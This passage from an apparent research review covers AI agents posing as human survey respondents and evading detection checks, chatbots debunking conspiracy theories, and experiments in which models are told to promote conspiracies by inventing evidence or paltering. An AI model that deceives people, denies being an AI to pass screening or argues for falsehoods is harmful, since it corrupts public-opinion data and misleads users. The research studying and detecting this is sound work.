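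Until simulations pass such tests, they are best used to generate hypotheses. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) does this by comparing several changes on simulated users to choose which to test on people. This is reasonable, because browser-extension studies and platform partnerships are expensive, and *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that models predict the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. If a simulation wrongly suggests that a change works, researchers waste one human study. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If simulated partisans are more stubborn than real ones, researchers may drop a remedy that would have worked.

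*Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers to train a survey program to choose which question to ask each person next. Errors in the simulation do less harm here because real people still supply all the opinions. A poor simulation makes the questionnaire less efficient, but it doesn't put invented views into the results.

### Simulated respondents in real polls

A model that can answer as a retired Republican teacher can also pose as one in a real survey. Such fake respondents distort what politicians, journalists and researchers think the public believes, whereas fake social media accounts try to influence the public directly.

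Westwood (2025) built a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to take surveys on its own, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which use questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model and hard for a person, such as reciting the US Constitution.

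Westwood then added one instruction to favour a party. The program had chosen the Republican candidate for president in 2028 in 38% of trials, but this rose to 97% when it was told to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. The party it claimed to belong to barely changed, so a pollster checking the mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed anything odd.

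A few fake respondents can change which candidate leads a close poll. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fakes would have changed the leader. In a poll of that size, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 17 extra supporters of the other candidate would put that candidate ahead. Paid human impostors could do the same, but a program is cheaper.

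Experiments are also vulnerable because Westwood's program could often guess what a researcher hoped to find. In a replication of a well-known study of support for military strikes, it identified the purpose in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the version. Fake participants who give the expected answer can create an effect that does not exist, whereas those who answer at random make a real effect look smaller.

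Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than infiltrating a panel, the pool of people a survey company repeatedly invites to take part. A fake panellist would need a believable account history and would have to get past checks across many surveys. They also point out that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot reproduce the result. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

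### How many there are, and how to find them

Estimates of how many survey respondents are fake differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an audit, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, attributes the flagged answers to old-fashioned scripted bots because their quality was so poor. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

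In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and almost no people. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. All the commercial agents with ordinary instructions failed at least one, as did six agents that independent experts had built, without seeing the survey, to escape detection.

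On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed the tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who looked up or pasted answers. The correction used earlier for classifiers gives a rough estimate of the share of AI agents on Prolific. If the tests catch every agent, and people online fail them as rarely as the people verified in person did (2.4%), the share is (6.0 − 2.4) ÷ (100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. But with only 200 respondents, Prolific's failure rate was not statistically different from that of the verified people.

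The responses flagged as suspect changed at least one result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the verified people did, averaging 2.33 compared with 0.86. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

No single check is enough to detect AI agents answering surveys. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agent set-ups through a survey 40 times each. Every set-up failed at least one check, but which checks they failed varied. Free-text answers separated the agents from 3,242 human participants better than timing or ratings did, although it is harder to judge one person's answer than to tell the groups apart. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards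 Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent, and that adding behavioural clues improved detection.

Asking respondents whether they are AI works only when operators have not told their agents to lie. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to claim to be human, and only one set-up regularly admitted using AI.

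Stricter identity checks can remove real people as well as bogus ones. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of screening 11,114 participants from November 2024. Matching participants to voter records made the estimates worse because it excluded valid respondents.

How a poll recruits people makes a larger difference. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and the Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bots on such panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Pew selects its own panellists, gives each a single account and sends them fewer than two surveys a month on average, so a cheat would earn about $22.

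Tchernichovski and Jacoby think most people now using survey agents do it for money (*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, 2026). Low pay deters such people, but it would not deter someone trying to move a poll. Zhang and colleagues' most evasive agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 payment, but 52 completed surveys would cost about $324. Getting 52 fake people into the same poll would be harder than paying for the surveys.

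## Can a conversation with a chatbot weaken belief in a conspiracy theory?

Psychologists have long treated conspiracy theories as a classic example of beliefs that resist evidence. The usual explanation is that a theory gives people a feeling of control, certainty or uniqueness, so they ignore facts that threaten it. Many theories are also hard to disprove, because believers can take missing evidence as a sign of a successful cover-up. Earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had modest results, with an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 measured effects in a review cited by Costello and colleagues.

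Their 2024 study tested the simpler explanation that believers had never heard a good answer to their particular evidence. Most later experiments follow its design.

### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment ran in January 2024 with American adults who take online surveys for pay. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They then answered the question "What is a significant conspiracy theory that you find credible and compelling?" and described the evidence or events that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The researchers kept 774 people after excluding those who had not described a conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below 50, or whose view the model had summarised wrongly.

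A random 60% of participants then had a conversation in which the model argued against their theory. Its system prompt contained the theory, the participant's reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them. The participant's written reasons were the opening message, so the model could address them from its first reply. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words. The other 40% talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. After three rounds, participants rated the same sentence again.

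Belief fell by 21% in the debunking group and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. These figures imply that the average believer started at about 82 and finished at about 65, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. The debunking conversation made most people less sure of their theory, but only 27% finished below the midpoint, no longer leaning towards it, compared with 2% of the control group.

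In a second, larger experiment, the researchers dropped the opening list of 15 theories in case it had prompted people to report beliefs they did not hold. They also disabled copying and pasting so that participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. The groups differed by 12.3 points, and by 11 points in a further sample from Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive.

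The effect also lasted. When participants in the first experiment rated their theory again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not noticeably risen again. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the estimated effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Beliefs the conversation had not covered also changed, but by less. The average rating of the 15 well-known theories fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Participants doubted most of those theories from the start, so their ratings had little room to fall. For the theories each person had initially believed, the average rating fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group. A fall in the control group is normal when researchers select high scores, because some of those scores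 were high by chance. Two months later, the groups still differed by 5.3 points.

In the second experiment, participants who had the debunking conversation became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue against people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory fell, but not by enough to rule out chance, and few had planned to protest before the conversation.

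To check whether the model was replacing one false belief with another, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims it made in example conversations on 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false. This is good evidence about GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on well-documented subjects, but the check covered a tiny part of what the model wrote, and the result is not evidence about other models.

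About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief did not fall on average, and the difference from other participants was statistically significant. This suggests the model did not simply talk people out of whatever they believed. But the group was so small that the estimated effect ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

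### The expression of concern and the corrected data

The journal *Science* published the study in September 2024. In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, awarded the study the Newcomb Cleveland Prize. In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the editors evaluate them.

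The notice, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two problems. The published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described. The public dataset also contained extra rows added by an error in merging code, which made some of the published values hard to reproduce. The authors had reported the problems to the journal the month before, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They supplied a corrected analysis and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

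The study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has included corrected files since 29 September 2026. The original paper counted 2,190 believers, but the corrected data contain 2,094 people who passed the screening, 748 from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. The primary analyses use the 2,044 believers who rated their theory both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still reports that belief fell by about 20%, and that the effect lasted two months and spread to other theories.

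The correction also changes some details of the method. The paper reports robust standard errors, which rely on fewer assumptions when estimating uncertainty, but the original code used ordinary ones, and so does the corrected analysis. The corrected analysis also covers protest intentions in only one of the second experiment's two survey waves. *Science* does not appear to have published a final correction by early December 2026, so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points, which come from the original analysis, may change slightly.

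An error that affected a few per cent of participants is unlikely to have created an effect this large. Independent experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results twice. He also said that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper.

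### Which part of the conversation changes minds

A debunking conversation combines several things that might change someone's mind, including facts, politeness, attention and the novelty of arguing with a machine. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same team, varied these conversations across eight groups totalling 1,297 people. The conversations still reduced belief after most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that this line of work altered both the framing of the conversation and the model's instructions, and identified relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 160 people, which is enough to detect the loss of a large effect but too few to rank versions that differ only slightly.

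People might also trust a chatbot because they think a machine has no political motive. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this with 955 people by presenting the AI to some of them as a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further and concludes that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI. This fits the 2024 study, where participants who distrusted generative AI changed their minds less, so the AI label is a disadvantage with such people.

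Research on debunking in general also favours specific facts. PsyPost describes an analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz of data from 28,000 people, in which messages that examined dates, timelines and numbers worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical. Offering another explanation of the event also helped. A language model can do both for almost any theory a person brings up. But a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory can also raise belief in it, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

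### Antisemitism and election fraud

Facts might matter less when a theory is part of someone's prejudices or political identity. In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello list a follow-up experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief compared with two control groups. Participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

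*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. In one kind of conversation, the model fitted its information to the participant's claim. In another, it also appealed to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Adding appeals to values made no significant difference, even on a subject central to many participants' politics.

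The plain statement is a useful comparison because it gave participants the same verdict without the argument. If people had changed their answers only because an authority told them they were wrong, the statement should have worked about as well as the conversation.

### Theories about events still in the news

The evidence against old conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landing, has accumulated for decades, and much of it is in models' training data. When a theory is about last week's shooting, nobody yet knows much about what happened. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested two such cases, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the first shooting, half of a nationally representative US sample had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

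The researchers recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views of the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views of the Kirk killing, all within 11 days of the event. Half had a debunking conversation of about seven minutes with one of Google's Gemini models, a quarter debated cats and dogs with it, and a quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event.

In the Trump experiment, belief fell by 7.0 points more after debunking than after the unrelated chat, and by 5.6 points more than after the fact list. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. The debunking conversation may have worked better than the list simply because the model supplied more information than 15 statements could.

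Costello and colleagues then classified what the model wrote. Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on facts and logic than in debates about older theories. More of its sentences urged caution while facts were missing, recommended credible sources or asked questions such as what evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. In the Kirk conversations, when more was known, its approach was much closer to usual.

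More people quit the debunking conversation than the alternatives. In the Trump experiment, 32 left the debunking group before the end, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from the fact-list group. If those who left resented the arguments, the results from those who stayed would overstate how well debunking worked. The researchers counted everyone who quit as having kept the same level of belief, then calculated a worst case in which the dropouts had distorted the results as much as possible. In that worst case, debunking still reduced belief more than the unrelated chat did, but its advantage over the fact list was no longer certain. In the Kirk experiment, both advantages held in the worst case too.

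The model can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations about Kirk, it said that nobody had murdered him, probably because he died after its training data ended. Excluding those conversations barely changed the immediate results. Outside an experiment, however, people could see a chatbot's denial of a well-known killing as part of a cover-up.

It is much less clear whether debunking one theory protects people against the next. Two months after the Trump experiment, police charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump. Compared with the other participants, people who had received the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second attempt. But only 270 of the original believers answered the follow-up. In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment, researchers asked 872 people about a mass shooting at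 a Michigan church and found no effect of the earlier conversation. Agreement with other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

### How large is the effect overall?

The two studies that report scale points show how much the effect varies. The first three rows use the original 2024 analysis.

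| Participants | Extra fall compared with an unrelated chat | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, first experiment | 16.8 points | 1.15 |
| 2024 study, second experiment | 12.3 points | 0.79 |
| 2024 study, Lucid sample | 11.0 points | 0.53 |
| Trump shooting | 7.0 points | 0.38 |
| Kirk killing | 7.5 points | 0.37 |

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of conversations with AI. That is nearly three times the average of 0.16 for earlier corrections. Dividing the effects in points in the table by the same effects in standard deviations gives a standard deviation of about 15 to 21 points, so the average fall was roughly 7 to 9 points. This is a better guide to what another such conversation would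 achieve than the 16.8 points of the first experiment.

Comparing the results in standard deviations slightly favours the 2024 study. It excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50, which narrowed the spread of answers and made a one-point change equal to a larger fraction of a standard deviation. The experiments on the shootings also included people whose views a model had classified as "maybe" conspiratorial. Believers overall in those two experiments averaged about 63 to 65 across several questions, so their scores had less room to fall than those in the first 2024 experiment, where the results imply an average of about 82. Part of the difference in results between old and new theories may therefore come from who took part.

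### Reflection and the wish to please

Believers can become less sure of a theory just by reflecting on its uncertainties, without a chatbot. A debunking conversation makes people think about their theory for several minutes, but the standard control group chats about cats and dogs, which takes their mind off it. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of reflection. Writing out the evidence does not explain the difference between the groups, because both did that before their first rating.

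The fact list is a stricter comparison because it kept participants thinking about the event, and debunking still did better. But people can read a list without examining any doubts. A better control would be a chatbot that asked people about their reasons and uncertainties but gave them no information. The best evidence that reflection is not the whole explanation comes from the eight-group experiment, which found that facts were the key ingredient. The Trump experiment suggests that reflection is part of the explanation, because belief still fell when the model had few facts to offer and asked more questions.

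Participants may also have reported less belief because they guessed that the researchers wanted this, which psychologists call a demand effect. The purpose of the 2024 study was easy to guess, since the model argued against a belief that people had just rated. Costello, Rabb and colleagues reply that earlier research found little evidence of demand effects in anonymous online experiments, and that after one or two months people would be unlikely to remember what a researcher wanted. The second reply is weaker for the theory that participants had discussed with the model, because those who saw the same sentence again might have remembered their last answer.

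Some of the results are also hard to explain by a wish to please. Participants who named a real conspiracy did not lower their ratings, though there were few of them. In the Trump experiment, people became less convinced of their own theory but no more trusting of the official explanation. A participant who only wanted to please would probably have changed both answers. The researchers suggest that trust did not rise because there was no clear official explanation yet. In the Kirk experiment, where there was one, trust rose by 5 points compared with the unrelated chat.

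### The most committed believers

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024), Daniel Toribio-Florez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, pointed out that the effects were smaller among committed believers. The 2024 study supports this, though the result depends on how commitment is defined. Among participants who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the effect in either main experiment. Among people with the strongest general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories listed, the effect was 9.1 points.

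People can be certain of a conspiracy theory without caring much about it. Someone may be sure that the CIA killed John F. Kennedy, for example, but rarely think about it. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, the participants who denied the 2020 result most strongly changed their views the most. The Kirk experiment also found a somewhat larger effect among people who started with stronger belief, while in the Trump experiment initial belief made no clear difference. High confidence leaves more room for belief to fall and does not seem to prevent it from falling. A theory's importance to a person's identity or daily life appears to be a larger obstacle than confidence.

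None of these experiments shows what would happen with people who run conspiracy forums, attend meetings or have friends who share the belief. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they studied paid survey-takers and do not know whether the method works on people active in such groups. Douglas and Sutton's complaint that firm believers are hard to recruit applies here too, since a person who expects researchers to be part of the plot is unlikely to sign up for a university survey.

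Participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to stay in the conversation. According to the 2024 paper, few entrenched believers would probably seek out a debunking chatbot. The paper suggests bringing the arguments to them, for example by showing AI-written summaries to people who search for a conspiracy theory, or by having AI social media accounts reply to posts that promote one. Such methods would reach more people, but most would probably read one reply and move on, whereas the experiments tested conversations of at least three rounds.

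The effect of these conversations across all believers depends on how many agree to take part. If a conversation lowers belief by 8 points and one believer in 20 agrees to have it, the average fall among all believers is 0.4 points. Those who agree would probably also be the believers who trust AI and public institutions most, and in the 2024 study the model changed such people's minds most easily.

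## Can a chatbot persuade people that a conspiracy theory is true?

Debunking conversations work mainly because the model gives people specific facts. But people can't easily check facts in the middle of a chat, so a model that invents evidence might persuade them just as well. Still, a model arguing for the truth might have an advantage, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and strong arguments move people more than weak ones.

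In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue against the theory (debunking) or for it, which they call "bunking".

### Why the researchers recruited people who were unsure

To compare bunking with debunking, the researchers asked participants to name a theory whose truth they were uncertain about. The average starting belief in the first experiment was about 55 out of 100, which left room for belief to move either way. Firm believers would have been unsuitable, because someone who rates a theory at 82 can move much further down than up. Testing bunking on sceptics and debunking on believers would not have worked either, because the two groups differ psychologically in many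 ways, and a difference in results might come from the people rather than the arguments. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

The experiments had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief in such groups. Random assignment therefore shows the difference between the effects of bunking and debunking, but estimating each effect separately requires assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points after bunking and fell by 12.1 after debunking. If thinking about a doubtful theory lowers belief by 3 points on its own, then bunking raised belief by about 17 points and debunking lowered it by about 9.

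### Similar averages, different conversations

The 1,092 participants in the first experiment talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. It argued either for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"), and the difference in the size of the two effects on belief was small enough to be due to chance.

Another 814 people talked with the ordinary GPT-4o under the same instructions. Their belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points when the model was told to argue for it and fell by 12.9 points when the model was told to argue against it. The ordinary model tried to persuade people in 97% of the conversations where it was told to argue for the theory, the same rate as the version without safeguards, so OpenAI's guardrails made little difference. One participant's confidence that the government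 spreads chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

Large changes were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side after debunking, compared with 7% after bunking. Bunking more often produced small increases, as if it had convinced people that the theory might have some merit. The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap in large changes. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. The average starting score was 55, so more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise.

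Participants also rated the bunking model more highly. It averaged 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how much new information it gave them, compared with 5.1 for the debunking model. They found its arguments stronger, its manner more collaborative, and the model no more biased. This is understandable, because the bunking model's arguments supported a suspicion they already half held, while the debunking model's arguments contradicted it. Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. That difference is very small and was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

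### An instruction to use only accurate information

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it took. To check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate, they used GPT-4 to split its replies into separate factual claims and Perplexity's Sonar, a model connected to a live search engine, to score each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). Sonar scored 95,707 claims from the first three experiments. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false and includes only concrete claims relevant to the participant's theory, about 12 or 13 per conversation.

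| Model | False claims, bunking | False claims, debunking | Change in belief, bunking | Change in belief, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction cut the bunking effect by almost two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. It often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in this 15% of conversations. Since belief rose by 4.6 points on average across all bunking conversations, it must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%. The instruction therefore reduced the effect both by leading the model to argue against the theory in some conversations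 and by weakening its case for the theory in the rest. By a rough calculation, the weaker case accounts for slightly more than half of the reduction.

The automated checker, Sonar, might rate a claim as false partly because it resembles a conspiracy theory, which would exaggerate the difference between bunking and debunking. That bias would not easily explain why false claims became much rarer when only the instruction changed. A more serious limitation is that the procedure assesses claims one at a time, so it cannot detect a misleading selection of true claims.

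### How true facts mislead

Most of what the bunking model said was accurate, even when it was free to lie. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model arguing for chemtrails could accurately state that the CIA once ran a secret mind-control programme and that aircraft can seed clouds to make rain. Neither fact is evidence that the trails behind airliners contain chemicals that control behaviour.

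Presenting only the true facts that favour a theory can greatly increase how likely it seems. Suppose ten true, independent facts bear on a theory. Three each double the odds that it is true, and seven each halve them. Someone who starts at even odds and learns all ten should end at 2³ ÷ 2⁷, or odds of 1 to 16, which is a probability of about 6%. Someone who hears only the three favourable facts and does not account for the selection ends at odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%.

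Order and wording can also mislead. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six facts relevant to a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. One version of the prompt was neutral, and the other mentioned an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment. Mentioning the goal rarely changed which facts a model included, but favourable facts tended to come earlier and the wording became more flattering to the institution. An example would be calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". The study measured slant in the text, not its effect on readers. It also gave the models only six facts, whereas a model arguing for a conspiracy theory has far more facts to choose from and can leave out far more.

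Language models that are allowed to lie seldom use only true statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), persuaders, mostly language models, argued for assigned answers to reasoning questions. When the models argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. Persuaders paltered, using misleading statements without any false ones, in only 1.4% of all conversations. Paltering is therefore likely to matter most where an operator or developer has prohibited lying.

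### Four newer models and the choice of operator

In the fourth experiment, researchers assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. They left the developers' safety settings unchanged but allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Bunking conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when bunking | Change in belief after bunking |
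|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

With the first three models, debunking lowered belief by 17 to 25 points, so neither debunking nor promoting conspiracy theories was consistently more effective. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, which suggests that making more false claims does not make a model more persuasive.

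When instructed to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. People who talked with it ended up believing the theory less. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, though GPT-5.2 still argued for the theory in about one conversation in five.

The accuracy instruction protects users only if the operator includes it. It could help a company keep its customer-service chatbot accurate, but a propagandist would leave it out. GPT-5.2's resistance constrains even a hostile operator, but only one who uses GPT-5.2, and that operator could switch to any of the other three models or to one without safeguards.

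People who use a standard chatbot for themselves face a smaller risk. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories, found that they generally countered the theories with facts and often directed users to reliable sources. The clearest exception was Grok-2 Mini in "Fun Mode", which answered very differently from the other chatbots. The company had offered this behaviour as a setting.

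### What people would post

Conspiracy theories spread when people repeat them, so participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. They rated how likely they would be to share each post but did not publish any. Five language models classified which side each post took.

After debunking, the proportion of participants who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, in which the model argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that proportion fell by 20.8 points. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posting intentions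 about three times as much as bunking did.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing false content can damage their reputation. This would explain why debunking reduced the wish to share a theory even among people whose belief did not fall. The same caution might affect what people admit to researchers, so real posting could respond differently to bunking. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier work found that people's intentions to share are an informative guide to what they really share. But much conspiracy content may come from a few very active accounts, and an experiment on people who are unsure provides little evidence about the people who run them.

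### Confident people and committed believers

The experiments did not test whether bunking can persuade sceptics or harden believers' views. The best indirect evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who analysed 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with a participant about a question with a known answer, in physics, probability or a similar subject. For people who had been 50% confident in their answer, arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage of about 1 percentage point, which fits the bunking results. For people who had been 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points.

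Nearly all of that advantage came from participants who were confident in a correct answer. The model's estimated success in talking people out of a correct answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. Among people with wrong answers, it fell only from 83% to 77%. If conspiracy beliefs work the same way, confident sceptics would resist bunking better than the unsure participants did, while confident believers would remain open to correction, as the debunking experiments suggest. But few people care much about the answer to a physics puzzle, and the model still persuaded most participants who were confident in a correct answer to abandon it.

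In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, another quiz experiment, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. Participants chose the answer it argued for 89% of the time when that answer was correct and 46% when it was wrong. This gap is much larger than in the earlier quiz experiment, but it can overstate the advantage of truth because the rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. If 70% would have answered correctly on their own, for example, the model would have gained 19 percentage points when truthful and 16 when deceptive.

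The similar averages are therefore a poor guide to how committed believers respond. Bunking can add little to a rating already near 100. It might still make a person more willing to act on the belief, but nobody measured that. Among people who were unsure, those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Party and ideology made no reliable difference.

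### People who never receive a correction

After the bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, as research ethics requires in studies that use such deception. A second AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%.

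The correction came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had heard and exposed the first chatbot as dishonest. Few corrections outside a laboratory are this thorough. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises decades of studies in which false claims continued to influence people's reasoning after an explicit retraction. A rating taken straight after the correction could miss such an influence. Because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, their experiments cannot establish how long an uncorrected belief would last.

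People do not reliably notice on their own that a chatbot is misleading them. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave participants four conversations with a model that always argued for the wrong answer. The model then disputed a fifth answer, which the participant had got right with high confidence. Of the participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, 21% gave in, compared with 48% of those who had received no feedback. The rate without feedback was no lower than the 38% who gave in to a model that had been right every time.

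*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people put a question to a supposed health assistant that gave false answers, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answers more credible when the style was more conversational. Nearly half of those offered a button to verify the information clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did.

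## Can language models reduce political hostility?

Dislike of the other party seldom rests on a single claim, so there is often nothing specific for a language model to debunk. Researchers have instead used language models to change how opponents talk to each other, what they can agree on and how much hostile material they see. Friendliness towards opponents and agreement on policy can change independently, so it matters which of them an experiment measured.

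### Rewording messages in an argument

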